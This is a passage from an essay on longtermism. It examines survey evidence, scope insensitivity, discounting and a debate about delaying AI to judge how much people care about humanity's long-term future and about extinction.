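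By the end of the 2024 discussion, the two sides disagreed less than their tone suggested. Barnett thought there was a more than 30% chance, and perhaps more than 40%, that alignment work is harmful on the total view. Shah agreed that harm was plausible, but thought AI systems would probably be less utilitarian than humans.

Barnett also warned against committing to a pause on odds of only 51% to 49% in its favour. That caution is sensible in most decisions, since the next argument could erase such a small edge, but on the total view small edges can be decisive. Suppose a ten-year delay makes human control one percentage point more likely, and human control has a 51% chance of making the future a tenth better and a 49% chance of making it a tenth worse. The delay then gains one part in 50,000 of the future's value on average. If civilisation could last a billion years, ten years of delay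 loses one part in 100 million, which is 2,000 times less. Someone who finds it absurd to decide the matter this way has a reason to doubt the total view, but not to think that view is neutral about delay.

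## What people say about human extinction

Parfit guessed that most people would see a bigger difference between peace and near-extinction than between near-extinction and extinction. Nobody tested this for 35 years, until Schubert and colleagues asked members of the public in Britain and the United States.

In an initial survey of 183 Americans, 78% said human extinction would be bad. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average answer was 6.0 for how strongly we need to prevent it, and 5.4 for whether funding prevention matters more than funding areas such as education and health care. The better people expected the future to be, the worse they thought extinction was. But they were close to neutral on whether the world gets better when a happy person comes into existence, as it does on the total view.

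### Testing Parfit's guess

In the main experiment, the researchers randomly split 1,251 British participants into five groups. The control group read about three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills 100%. Participants ranked these from best to worst. Those who ranked no catastrophe first and extinction last then said whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80% dying, or between 80% and 100% dying. Only 23% of them chose the second difference, meaning they found extinction uniquely bad.

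The other four groups answered the same question with one change each. For one group, the victims were zebras. For another, the catastrophe left people unable to have children instead of killing them. A third group read that they should consider the long-term consequences, and that humanity could recover from losing 80% of its people but would have no future if everyone died. The fourth was told that humanity, if it survived, would live for a very long time without war, crime or sadness.

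The researchers repeated all five versions with 855 Americans, and two of the versions with 196 Oxford students and with 71 people who named reducing existential risk as their most important cause. The table gives the share who found extinction uniquely bad.

| Version | British public | US public | Oxford students | People committed to reducing existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
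| Zebras instead of people | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Sterilisation instead of death | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Reminder of long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Survival leads to a utopia | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Schubert and colleagues think people in the control group focused mostly on the victims. Far more people die in the first step than in the second, so anyone who thinks mainly of the deaths will find the first step worse. The zebra and sterilisation versions were meant to weaken that focus. Another possible explanation for the zebra result is that people are used to thinking of wild animals as species and of humans as individuals.

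The sterilisation version is a cleaner test, but its result in the United States fell just short of statistical significance, with the share who found extinction uniquely bad rising by ten percentage points (*p* = 0.059). In the two countries combined, 39% found universal sterilisation uniquely bad, compared with 22% in the control groups, so the effect is probably real but smaller among Americans.

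I find the level more surprising than the rise.

Even when nobody dies, 53% of the British participants and 71% of the Americans thought that going from no sterilisation to sterilising 80% of people was a bigger step than going from 80% to 100%, although only the second step ends humanity. This is some evidence against Habryka's claim that almost anyone would see universal infertility as a catastrophe because humanity would end. His supporters could reply that infertility is a terrible loss for people who want children, and that the first step makes four times as many of them infertile.

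Participants who ranked the three outcomes in an unexpected order were not asked the main question. In Britain this excluded 17% of the control group and 22% of the group that read the reminder. Even if all of them are counted as denying that extinction is uniquely bad, the share who say it is rises from 19% in the control group to 39% with the reminder and 67% with the utopia. The exclusions matter more for the Oxford students, because they removed a third of the control group. Counting those students in the same way lowers the Oxford share from 37% to 24%, not far above the public's 19%.

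The people committed to reducing existential risk gave very different answers, which suggests that people's answers are related to what they do. This doesn't show whether their views or their commitment came first. Many of them had probably met Parfit's argument before, and the percentages come from only 28 and 37 answers.

### How much weight the majority answer allows

It is tempting to conclude that three-quarters of the British public care little about humanity's future. The question can't show that. As before, let *L* be the number of present deaths that would be as bad as the end of humanity, over and above the deaths it involves. In a world of eight billion people, the first step kills 6.4 billion, and the second kills 1.6 billion and ends humanity. The second step is worse only if

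1.6 billion + *L* > 6.4 billion, so *L* > 4.8 billion.

Someone who thought the end of humanity was as bad as another four billion deaths would therefore agree with the majority. Few participants will have made this calculation, but people can give the majority answer and still care a great deal about the future.

The minority answer is also compatible with a wide range of views. A person with an *L* of five billion would find extinction uniquely bad but would still reject the ten-year AI delay discussed earlier, which was worth accepting only if *L* was above 60 billion. On the total view, with 10<sup>16</sup> future lives, *L* would be more than 100,000 times that threshold. The experiment shows whether a person's *L* is high enough to make extinction uniquely bad, but the hardest policy choices depend on how much higher it is.

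### Neglect or indifference

People on both sides of the debate about AI cite this study. Barnett quotes its finding that people asked in the most straightforward way do not find extinction uniquely bad, and treats it as evidence that most people aren't longtermists. He accepts that they have some concern for humanity's future, but says it would have to be very strong to override their interest in whether they develop Alzheimer's or their parents die.

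Others emphasise the effect of the reminder, which doubled the share of participants who found extinction uniquely bad. The Psychologist, a magazine of the British Psychological Society, reported that most people don't share Parfit's view until they go beyond their gut feeling. Schubert and colleagues likewise conclude that the control group's answers partly reflect a failure to think about the long term. This is a reasonable inference, because the reminder contained little that participants didn't already know, and reminding people of something they don't care about shouldn't change their answers.

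However, the reminder also directed people's attention to "the long-term consequences", which were in bold. No group read a matching reminder about the billions of victims, or about how bad the future might be. Some participants may have guessed which answer the researchers thought more sophisticated and given it. Of those who read the reminder, half of the British participants and 61% of the Americans still thought the first step was greater.

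The utopia version is less open to this objection because it mainly changes the facts. Anyone who cares about the quality of future lives has a reason to answer differently when those lives will be wonderful. But participants were also told that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture forever. Some may have changed their answer because of the lost happiness and others because of the lost culture, so the result doesn't show whether they hold the total view or are attached to humanity.

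*Preferences for the long-term continuation of humanity*, a poster by Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, describes a study meant to separate concern for how long humanity lasts from concern for how many people ever live. Participants compared a humanity of one million people at a time lasting 300,000 years with a humanity of one billion at a time lasting 300 years. The total number of people and their happiness were equal, so the two histories are equally good on the total view. People preferred the longer, smaller humanity. This fits Frick's idea that we want humanity to last without wanting as many people as possible. But participants may instead have preferred it because a thousand times as many people would be alive to face the end in the shorter history.

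Schubert and colleagues also gave participants the Cognitive Reflection Test, which measures how well people resist the first answer that comes to mind. In both countries, higher scorers were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. This could mean careful thought leads people towards Parfit's view, but higher scorers may also differ in other ways, such as what they have read.

Barnett asks, "How could we actually know what people ultimately value upon reflection?" Researchers could learn more by giving people arguments on both sides, varying the order, and asking for their views again a month later. If most people reached the same view whichever argument they heard first, and kept it, the arguments probably revealed something they already valued. If their answers followed the latest argument or soon drifted back, the arguments would have created the view.

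My own reading of the evidence so far is that neither word fits well.

People seem to care about both the victims and the future without having decided how to weigh one against the other, so how bad they say extinction is depends on which they have in mind. In his summary of the research, Schubert says that the public's views on the badness of extinction "may be relatively unstable", partly because most people haven't thought much about it. In the discussion of Bostrom's 2026 paper, Habryka similarly called people's concern for humanity's future quite strong but not particularly coherent.

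### How likely, and how urgent

Someone can think extinction would be terrible without wanting governments to make preventing it their top priority. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) examined this in five studies with 2,147 people in the United States and China, reported in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (earlier titled *Beliefs about the end of humanity*). The table compares their first American sample with the Chinese one.

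| | United States (185 people) | China (143 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction in the next 100 years would be bad | 69% | 70% |
| It would be neither good nor bad | 25% | 21% |
| It would be good | 7% | 9% |
| Median estimate of its chance this century | 5% | 15% |
| Median chance at which preventing it should be the very highest priority | 30% | 40% |
| People whose threshold was above their own estimate | 71% | 64% |

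The American estimate of 5% is close to the median of 6% in a survey of 80 experts on extinction risk. The thresholds stand out because a 30% chance of everyone dying amounts to 2.4 billion expected deaths, before counting any later generations. But people who set a high threshold aren't necessarily indifferent, because what deserves priority also depends on how much anyone can do about the risk. In the American sample, 92% thought some action could reduce the risk at least slightly, though Coleman and colleagues note that people might still expect the reduction to be too small to justify heavy spending.

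The Americans' answers were also hard to reconcile with each other. When the researchers asked about extinction on its own, 63% agreed that reducing the risk should be "the very highest priority of governments and society in general". Yet 71% of the same sample gave a threshold above their own estimate of the risk, which implies that it shouldn't be the highest priority. At least a third of the sample must have given both answers.

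They also thought the world should spend far more on prevention. The median participant guessed that 2% of global income goes to reducing extinction risk and wanted 11%, roughly what the world spends on health care. That figure is hard to take literally, because when 251 other Americans ranked eight social issues, health care came first on average and preventing extinction came sixth, behind poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. Only transport and car crashes ranked lower.

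People differed a lot from that average. The ranks they gave extinction had a standard deviation of 2.7, compared with 2.3 for ranks picked at random. Many people must therefore have put extinction near the top of the list, and many others near the bottom.

Coleman and colleagues then tried to change people's priorities. In one experiment with 1,000 Americans, they asked half to first consider a risk to a city of one million people, to make the scale of human extinction more vivid. This group's median threshold for making extinction the top priority was 9.5%, compared with 20% for the other half. But the two groups divided limited resources between extinction and issues such as health care in almost the same way.

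Another experiment gave people 10 to 15 minutes of training in multiplying the probability of an outcome by how good or bad it would be. Most learned the method (85% got at least two of three practice problems right), but the training had no detectable effect on their thresholds or priorities. It did lower their median estimate of the chance of extinction from 12% to 5%, so more of them than before would have said the risk was below their threshold.

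The researchers suggest that people's priorities may be relatively fixed, but a difference between their control groups is some reason to doubt this. On a scale from −3 (strongly favour the other issue) to +3 (strongly favour preventing extinction), the control group averaged +0.5 in the city experiment and −0.7 in the training experiment. The first group had just read about a risk that would kill everyone if it happened, while the second had just estimated how likely extinction was, so context may affect people's priorities even when arguments don't. The difference could also be due to chance or to other differences between the samples.

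### The Longtermism Beliefs Scale

Other research has measured how many people already agree with longtermist ideas. *Longtermism Beliefs* (Syropoulos, Law and colleagues, 2023) introduced the Longtermism Beliefs Scale, a questionnaire about protecting humanity's long-term future. Syropoulos, Law and colleagues (2025) describe a scale with the same format under a different name. It has seven statements, such as "Positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time." Participants rate their agreement from 0 to 100 for generations living 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and one million years from now.

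Most people show less concern for more distant generations. But in each of the 2025 paper's four studies that used the final scale, 17% to 23% of participants showed high concern at every distance. *Caring for present and future generations alike* (Syropoulos, Law and Young, 2024) defined longtermists as people who scored at least 75 for both near and distant generations, and put their share at 23.5%. *The case for longtermism* (Syropoulos, Law and Young, 2024) found a share of about 25%, and those people also supported climate policies more strongly.

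These figures probably overstate how many people would value the far future as much as the present. The statements are easy to agree with, and Syropoulos and colleagues acknowledge that none of them involves giving up present welfare for future welfare. After reading a short description of longtermism, 63% of one sample called themselves longtermists. In addition, the participants were paid American volunteers from an online survey site, and in most samples Democrats outnumbered Republicans by more than two to one.

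The answers also depend on whether people compare several dates. In an early version, people who first rated their concern for generations 100 years away averaged 6.1 out of 7, and those who first rated generations 10,000 years away averaged almost exactly the same. Concern declined with distance only when people rated several dates. Someone who hears only about the far future may therefore express as much concern for it as someone else does for their great-grandchildren.

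One of the 2025 studies did force a trade-off, by asking people to divide 100 points of moral concern among 12 groups, including family, strangers, animals and future people. People who had expressed strong concern for every generation up to a million years away gave 61 points to family and others close to them and only 8 to future generations. Everyone else gave 70 and 4.

The scale predicts behaviour, but weakly. In another study, participants could do a tedious number-spotting task to earn small donations for a charity that protects future generations. The high scorers completed an average of 3.3 out of 12 possible pages, compared with 2.1 for everyone else. Scores accounted for about 4% of the variation in pages completed.

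In the 2024 work on moral regard, high scorers showed more regard for present-day strangers and outsiders as well as for future people, although critics of longtermism sometimes suggest that its supporters care less about people alive today. We would expect this result if the scale partly measures general goodwill. It is weaker evidence of what these people would do if helping future generations meant letting present people die.

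### Replacement by AI

No survey seems to ask directly whether replacement by AI would be as bad as extinction. Android Central's *Poll shows most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day* reports on a YouGov survey of 1,770 American adults in October 2025, which covered what people expect to happen, not how bad they think it would be. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) asked members of the public whether AI systems with experiences of their own should be protected like pets or respected like other people. Someone could say yes to either and still think it would be a disaster for such systems to replace us.

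Better data may come from nationally representative surveys that ORI plans to run on what Americans think about extinction and other global catastrophes. The surveys are part of *The End of the World*, a project that began in May 2025.

A survey question about AI replacing humanity would need careful wording. The psychologist Matthew Billet told DW that some people take "the end of the world" to mean human extinction, while others take it to mean the collapse of civilisation or even its transformation into a utopia. "AI takeover" could easily be as ambiguous. Beliefs about who is responsible may also affect the answers. According to UCI School of Social Ecology's *Apocalypse now*, people who thought the end was near and that humans were causing it supported more extreme action against global risks, while those who thought divine forces controlled it were less likely to support prevention.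 People might judge an AI takeover more harshly than an asteroid strike because someone would be to blame, even if they thought the losses were the same.

A new study could start from Schubert and colleagues' utopia version, but have AI systems kill everyone and then live happily for a very long time, in a future as good as the one humans would have had. People who cared only about future happiness would no longer judge the step from 80% to 100% of people dying to be greater than the step from none to 80%, because the good future would happen either way. People who wanted humanity itself to continue would give the same answer as before. Another version could have the AI systems take control but leave everyone alive, which would show how much people mind losing control when nobody dies.

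## Whether concern grows with the number of people at stake

The case for putting future generations first depends on how many people could live in the future. Someone who cares no more about 10<sup>16</sup> future lives (Bostrom's estimate for a billion years on Earth) than about 10<sup>10</sup> will find most of that case irrelevant. In several experiments with far smaller numbers, what people would pay or do depended surprisingly little on how many birds or people were at stake.

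### Paying to save birds

In 1989 a US court ruled that polluters could owe money for harm to wildlife and wild places that people value but never use, if someone could measure the loss reliably. The survival of a wild duck has no market price, so economists estimate its value by *contingent valuation*, asking people in surveys what they would pay for it. After the Exxon Valdez oil spill that year, Exxon hired a team at the Research Triangle Institute, a non-profit research organisation, to examine whether the method works.

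Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues collected 1,205 questionnaires at two shopping malls in suburban Atlanta for *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (1992). Respondents read that migratory waterfowl were dying in ponds of waste oil in the southwestern United States, and that wire nets over the ponds would prevent this. They then wrote down the most their household would agree to pay each year, in higher prices, for the nets. The three versions of the questionnaire differed only in the number of birds.

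| Birds saved each year | Share of the 8.5 million birds on the flyway, as described | Mean payment | Median payment | Answers analysed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | "much less than 1 percent" | $80 | $25 | 288 |
| 20,000 | "less than 1 percent" | $78 | $25 | 286 |
| 200,000 | "about 2 percent" | $88 | $25 | 281 |

People offered an average of $80 to save 2,000 birds and $88 to save 200,000, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Valuing every bird equally would have meant paying $8,000 for the larger number, but few households could afford that, so an exactly proportional increase was unlikely. A parallel experiment asked 1,607 shoppers about limiting the damage from oil spills. Among those who named their own figure, people asked about small spills offered more than people asked about all spills, including small ones.

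Kahneman and Knetsch (1992), in *Valuing public goods*, studied goods that are part of larger goods. They telephoned three groups. The first group said how much they would pay for better environmental services, then how much of that sum should go to disaster preparedness, and then how much of that portion to rescue equipment and personnel. The second group started with disaster preparedness, and the third was asked only about rescue equipment and personnel. Carson (1997), in *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope*, gives the average amounts.

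| | Started with environmental services (66 people) | Started with disaster preparedness (78 people) | Rescue only (74 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental services | $136 | – | – |
| Disaster preparedness | $29 | $152 | – |
| Rescue equipment and personnel | $14 | $75 | $123 |

People were willing to pay between $120 and $155 for whatever they heard about first, and either $14 or $123 for rescue equipment, depending on what they had heard about before it.

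Richard Carson, an economist who defends these surveys, doesn't think this is very damaging. Ordinary economic theory predicts that a good will be worth less to people who have just paid for others. He adds that people asked about environmental services had little reason to think these included disaster preparedness. Both points are fair. He also sees the comparison between disaster preparedness and rescue equipment as support for his view, since people offered more for the larger good. The median payment doubled from $25 to $50, but the mean rose by only about a quarter.

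### Lives as a share of those at risk

Payments for birds might not show how people value human lives. *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life* (Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues, 1996) reports studies based on the refugee crisis that followed the killing in Rwanda in 1994. In the first study, 54 students imagined being officials of a small, developing country. Two aid programmes would each supply clean water and save 4,500 refugees from cholera, one in a camp of 11,000 people and the other in a camp of 250,000. The students compared each programme with the same jobs and transport programmes at home, never directly with the other. On a scale from −6 to +6, they slightly favoured aid to the small camp (+0.45) and slightly opposed aid to the large one (−0.20).

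The questionnaire ended with a direct question about which camp was the better place to save the 4,500 lives. Of the respondents, 44% chose the small camp, 14% chose the large camp, and 42% had no preference.

The second study asked 162 students about a plane carrying a water purifier that could keep about 1,500 people alive each day. They rated the benefit at 6.5 out of 8 in a camp of 11,000 and 4.5 in a camp of 250,000. They would have sent the plane to the small camp 93% of the time and to the large one 59% of the time. These results leave out the 17% who thought the plane would save more people in the small camp. There is little sign that the preference came from practical worries, such as that a little water in a huge, desperate camp might start a riot, or that the people it cured might catch the disease again. Only one student in the first study mentioned riots, and in the second the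 ratings didn't drop any further where the shortage was worst.

In the third study, 165 students said how many lives a treatment would have to save each year to deserve $10 million from a charity. About two-thirds required more lives saved when the disease killed more people. Their median was 9,000 lives for a disease that killed 15,000 people a year and 100,000 for one that killed 290,000. Another 28% gave the same number for every disease, with a median of 100.

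People will often spend more to rescue a known individual than to save a statistical life. The main reason Jenni and Loewenstein found, in two studies, was that a rescue can save a high proportion of those at risk.

This habit could raise or lower concern about extinction. Preventing extinction saves everyone at risk, which is the largest possible share. But a project that lowers the risk by one in a million may seem too small to matter.

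### Why the numbers have so little effect

Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade (1999), in *Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions?*, think people often judge a group by a typical member. A shopper who reads about 20,000 birds might picture one duck covered in oil and report, in dollars, how much the picture upsets them. They would picture the same duck if there were a hundred times as many birds. As evidence, the paper shows that dollar answers behave much like other ways of expressing a feeling. Visitors to a San Francisco science museum judged 37 public problems, each visitor using one of four scales. Ranking the problems by willingness to pay gave a similar order to ranking them by political support for action, with a rank correlation of 0.84. One feeling behind both answers would explain this, but so would people being willing to pay for the causes they support.

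Kahneman and Knetsch proposed that people who contribute to a good cause are paying for moral satisfaction, which may be about as great for helping 2,000 birds as for helping 200,000. Baron and Greene (1996), in *Determinants of insensitivity to quantity in valuation of public goods*, ran 11 experiments whose results were generally inconsistent with this account and also didn't fit the idea that people have a fixed budget for such causes. They favour an explanation based on prominence, in which some features of a good stand out to people more than its quantity does.

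Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues compare how people value lives to how the senses work. One candle makes an obvious difference in a dark room and almost none in a bright one. Similarly, saving 1,000 people feels like more when 2,000 are in danger than when 99,000 are, an effect they call *psychophysical numbing*. An article from the British Academy attributes the numbing to experience. Most fatal events kill few people, so we have many small death tolls to compare with each other and very few large ones. If that is right, people in countries where mass deaths are common should respond to numbers differently from people in Britain.

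These explanations predict different patterns of concern for the long-term future. If people become numb to large numbers, each additional future life should still add to their concern, but by less as the total grows. If people respond to a typical image, the number may not matter at all, and their concern will depend on whether they imagine children playing or a ruined city.

### What better surveys find

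Exxon's critics could reply that people filling in a form at a shopping mall don't read it very carefully. The question mattered legally because the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), a US government agency, had to write rules for assessing damage from oil spills. It appointed a panel that included the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow.

Arrow, Solow and colleagues (1993), in *Report of the NOAA Panel on Contingent Valuation*, called the bird result "very striking". They accepted that each additional bird might be worth less than the one before, but found it hard to see why people would pay a good deal for the first 2,000 birds and nothing for any more. They also noted that the study might be flawed, because shoppers who read "much less than 1 percent" and those who read "about 2 percent" may both conclude that few of the birds are in danger.

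The panel decided that courts could use a survey as the starting point for assessing damages if it met strict conditions. One condition, now known as the scope test, was that answers had to vary adequately with the size of the harm.

People don't always ignore quantity. In 1997, Carson listed more than 30 surveys in which separate groups valued different amounts of something and gave significantly different answers, and only a handful in which the answers clearly didn't differ. Nineteen of the surveys that found a difference concerned things that people value largely without using, like the birds. Those that found none tended to have small samples or poor designs, or to interview people by telephone or in shopping malls.

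But a survey could pass Carson's test with any increase large enough to rule out chance. He says himself that the test implies nothing about how large the increase should be, and for the long-term future the size is what matters. Three of the results he reports are informative about this:

- When he reanalysed the bird data without the most extreme answers, going from almost no birds to 2% of them raised the predicted payment from about $47 to $64.
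- When 87 people talked through their answers to the same bird questionnaire with an interviewer in the room, his analysis implies that a hundred times as many birds roughly doubled what a typical person would pay.
- In a survey about wilderness in the Rocky Mountain states, people offered an average of $29 to protect one area and $79 to protect all 57, though the single area held only about a tenth of the land.

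All three show sensitivity to quantity, but the response is far from proportional. Some of the shortfall must be due to household budgets, which limit what people can pay without limiting how much they care. Economists still disagree about how much sensitivity is enough. *On the adequacy of scope test results* (Chapman, Bishop and colleagues, 2016) replies to critics who had proposed criteria for an adequate response. Nearly all earlier surveys had published too little data to show whether they met those criteria.

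### From eight billion to 10<sup>16</sup>

The table shows how much it matters whether concern grows in proportion to the number of lives at stake or more slowly. It compares four curves for *V*(*n*), a person's concern for *n* lives, assuming the person counts a future life the same as a present one. One curve is a power law with an exponent of 0.32, which Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues report from a study of how large people thought the death tolls of wars were. On that curve, a war with ten times the deaths seems about twice as bad.

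| *V*(*n*) | Concern for 10<sup>16</sup> lives, relative to 8 billion | Going from 80% dead to extinction, relative to going from peace to 80% dead | People saved for certain who would matter as much as a one-in-a-million chance of saving 10<sup>16</sup> |
|---|---|---|---|
| *n* | 1.25 million times | 1.6 million times | 10 billion |
| √*n* | 1,100 times | 1,200 times | 10,000 |
| *n*<sup>0.32</sup> | 89 times | 95 times | 0.002 |
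| ln(1 + *n*) | 1.6 times | 0.6 times | 0.00004 |

The middle column uses Schubert and colleagues' question about 80% of people dying. The first step is the loss of 6.4 billion lives, and the second raises the total loss to 10<sup>16</sup>, so the figure is [*V*(10<sup>16</sup>) − *V*(6.4 billion)] / *V*(6.4 billion).

Even if concern grows only with the square root of the number of people, the future still matters 1,100 times as much as everyone now alive, and extinction is still uniquely bad. Of these four curves, only the logarithm makes the first step greater than the second, which is how most of the public judged it. So even someone who counts every future life could give the same answer as the public, if their concern grows very slowly with the number of people.

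The last column changes far more. On the square-root curve, 10<sup>16</sup> lives have a value of 100 million, so a one-in-a-million chance of saving them has a value of 100, the same as saving 10,000 people for certain. The same cut in risk saves 8,000 present lives in expectation, so the future no longer far outweighs the present. On the two flatter curves, a one-in-a-million chance of saving the whole future matters less than saving one life. The usual argument for longtermism therefore works only if concern stays nearly proportional to the number of lives, even when that number is very large.

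This depends on the order of the calculation. The last column was calculated by valuing each outcome and then averaging those values. A person who averaged first would get ten billion expected lives, which has a higher value than 10,000 lives on every curve in the table.

The figures for the logarithm also depend on an arbitrary choice of unit. Counting in billions of lives instead of single lives changes the 1.6 to about 7. No one has shown that a curve fitted to wars holds for numbers a billion times larger. Even in the study of wars, the exponent rose from 0.32 to 0.99 when people read the same casualties expressed as deaths per day.

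### A mistake, or a concern that was never about totals

Longtermists can use this evidence to defend their view. If people respond weakly to numbers even when the victims are real and alive, their lack of interest in 10<sup>16</sup> future lives doesn't tell us what those lives are worth. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues believe that in most circumstances "a life is a life", so saving 200 people is worth twice as much as saving 100. Slovic (2024), in *Valuing life*, writes of "profound incoherence" in how we protect a single person in danger but value the same person less as one of many victims. *Compassion fade and the challenge of environmental conservation* describes evidence that compassion can even shrink as the number of victims rises, which is very hard to defend as a considered value.

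The jump from 0.32 to 0.99 also supports this reading, because a value that changes so much when someone divides the same deaths by the length of the war seems more like an illusion than a conviction.

The same experiments can also be read as evidence that people never cared about totals. Arrow and colleagues observe that if people value the diversity of species, the death of a great many birds is no loss to them so long as no species is in danger. They could then give the same answer for 2,000 birds and 200,000 without making a mistake. (That answer should be zero, so this doesn't justify the $80 some shoppers offered.) Frick's idea that we can cherish humanity without wanting more of it is similar. If most people think this way, a longtermist can't tell them that they already care about the future and have only failed to multiply that concern by the number of people at stake.

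Kahneman and colleagues think the dollar amounts people give in surveys express attitudes, and that people often have no precise underlying preference. If so, the public may not place any definite value on 10<sup>16</sup> lives, beyond a general feeling that the end of humanity would be awful.

Strong longtermism could still be true, but its supporters would have to persuade people of it instead of claiming that it makes explicit what people already believe.

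Neither conclusion follows from the experiments alone. The refugees and the cholera were real, so the mistake, if it is one, is giving too little weight to people who exist. Correcting it commits us to counting each of eight billion lives equally, but not to counting people who will exist only if humanity survives. Someone with a person-affecting view could take full account of the numbers and still see no loss if those people never exist. Weak responses to numbers also don't prove that we never cared about totals. If they proved it for future generations, they would prove it for cholera victims too, and hardly anyone would say on reflection that it makes no difference how many refugees survive.

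### Evidence that could separate them

Comparing options side by side can show whether people stand by their answers. The students who had set higher thresholds for deadlier diseases also ranked three treatments on a single page. One would save 10,000 of the 15,000 people a disease killed each year, another 15,000 of 160,000, and the third 20,000 of 290,000. A majority ranked the treatments by the number of lives saved, and only about 16% ranked them by the share of deaths prevented. The majority seem to have corrected an error once they could see it.

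Arrow and colleagues rejected asking each person about harms of several sizes, because people might give larger figures for larger harms just to seem consistent. Carson answers with a survey about Mono Lake in California, in which the same people valued three successive rises in the water level. They valued the second rise more than the first but the third much less than either, apparently because it would topple many of the lake's famous rock towers. So people can consider several sizes at once without automatically giving larger figures for larger changes. Still, Kahneman and colleagues note that a direct comparison can reverse the order of people's separate judgements by making some features stand out, so it isn't obvious that the comparison should always take precedence.

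A survey about the future would also have to check whether people believe the scenario it describes. In one study that Carson reviews, people offered less to preserve all of Kentucky's horse farms than to preserve 75% of them, probably because they didn't believe anyone could save them all. A future of 10<sup>16</sup> people is much harder to believe in than that.

A study could distinguish the two readings by asking about present and future lives together. Participants could first judge, on separate days, a rescue that saves 2,000 refugees and one that saves 200,000. They could also judge a future with a trillion people and one with a hundred trillion. Both futures would be equally long and equally happy, so a wish for humanity to last would give no reason to prefer the larger one. The researchers would then show participants their answers side by side and let them revise. If people greatly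 widened the gap between their judgments in both pairs, their neglect of large futures was probably the same mistake as their neglect of large rescues. If they widened it only for the rescues, they would be counting the lives of refugees while wanting something other than a larger total from the future.

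## What saving, spending and policy show about concern for the future

Telling a survey that you care about the future requires no sacrifice, so some of the people arguing about Bostrom's 2026 paper on AI timing looked at what people and governments do. Habryka had claimed that most people care strongly about humanity's future. Barnett replied that almost every measure he could think of seemed to count against this claim. He cited research on discounting and personal finances, falling birth rates, politics that is nearly all about people alive today, and weak action on climate change after decades of debate.

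Habryka's evidence was that governments plan decades ahead in climate regulations and expect nuclear waste stores to hold for hundreds of years. He thinks policy is short-sighted mainly because the future is hard to predict. Extinction is an exception because people can easily predict that a country will have no citizens later if everyone in it dies.

Bostrom answered that governments act more as if they wanted to benefit present citizens than as if they were neutral between everyone who might ever live. They spend much less on nuclear waste and climate change than on amenities for people alive now. They also borrow to pay for present consumption, so they may even leave later generations worse off on balance.

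### How the claims hold up

Barnett is right that birth rates have fallen, from a world average of about five children per woman in the 1960s to a little over two. But people decide for themselves how many children to have, and one couple's decision has almost no effect on whether humanity survives. Even if every country's birth rate fell to 1.5 children per woman and stayed there, the world's population would take about 600 years to shrink from eight billion to ten million. Someone can want few or no children and still be horrified at the thought that one day no more children will be born.

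Barnett said that emissions and temperatures keep rising every year. Both trends are clearly upward, but emissions fell in 2009 and 2020, and some years are cooler than the one before. Rich countries have done more than these trends suggest, and the United States and the European Union both emit less than they did in 2005. Climate change also harms people alive today, many of whom will still be alive in 2050, so weak action on it is not purely a failure to care about later generations. For the same reason, a climate target for 2050 is only modest evidence for Habryka's view.

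Habryka understated his other example. American standards for the proposed nuclear waste repository at Yucca Mountain in Nevada limit how much radiation people nearby may receive over the next million years. But the repository has never opened, and spent fuel from American power stations is still in temporary storage. Writing a rule about the distant future is much cheaper than building something that meets it. The rule is also probably strict partly because people living nearby fear radiation.

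Bostrom's claim about spending is easy to confirm. The US government pays out more in Social Security benefits in a day than it has spent on defending the planet from asteroids since 2015. His point about debt is harder to judge. Governments worldwide owe more than 90% of a year's global output, but later generations will inherit the bonds as well as the debts, and whatever roads, schools and medical research the borrowing paid for. They may also be richer than we are, as past generations have usually been richer than their parents, so the debt alone doesn't show that we have made them worse off. Bostrom's claim is fair because he said only that governments "may be" doing this.

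### What discount rates measure

Discounting is the most studied of Barnett's examples. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) cites a review of experiments in which the average person discounted the future by about 33% a year. Models of whole economies typically use about 5%. At 33%, $100 received in ten years is worth about $6 today, compared with $61 at 5%. Someone who discounted everything by 33% a year would save very little for retirement.

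The experimental figures depend heavily on how researchers ask the question. When they asked people what sum in 30 years would be as good as $100 today, the median answer was $10,000, a discount rate of about 17% a year. When they asked what sum today would be as good as $100 in 30 years, the median was $50, a rate of just over 2%. Such answers also reflect inflation, doubts about whether the money will ever arrive, and people's expectation that they will be richer later. Most of these influences raise the estimates, so people's pure time preference could be far lower than 33%, and possibly zero.

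A more basic problem is that these rates mostly describe how people treat their own money, and an impatient person may still care about strangers born in 2200. In *Measuring time preferences in large surveys*, people's patience in an experimental task did not predict their views on policy. Their self-rated patience did predict those views, but it also predicted approval of a policy with no clear connection to time, which suggests that some people gave answers that sounded good.

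### Lives now or lives later

For *Preferences for Life Saving Programs* (1994), Cropper, Aydede and Portney surveyed about 3,000 American households by telephone, asking people to choose between two pollution programmes that cost the same. One would save 100 people now, and the other would save a different number, such as 200, after a delay. The researchers then asked a follow-up question that changed the number of lives or the length of the delay, and used the answers to estimate how many later lives the median person considered equal to one life today.

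| Delay | Later lives equal to one life today | Yearly discount rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 2.3 | 16.8% |
| 10 years | 3 | 11.2% |
| 25 years | 6 | 7.4% |
| 50 years | 11 | 4.8% |
| 100 years | 44 | 3.8% |

Forty-seven percent of people preferred saving 100 lives now to saving 7,000 lives 100 years from now, but about 10% chose saving lives later even when it meant saving fewer people.

The reasons people gave for their choices make this weaker evidence for Barnett than it first appears. Cropper and colleagues asked a group in Washington, D.C. why they had chosen the present over delays of both 25 and 50 years. Of these, 31% said technological progress would provide ways to save people in the future, and 15% said the future was uncertain. They seem to have doubted that the later programme would save more lives, so we can learn little from their choices about how much they value a later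 life. Another 32% said one should live day by day, which is much closer to real discounting.

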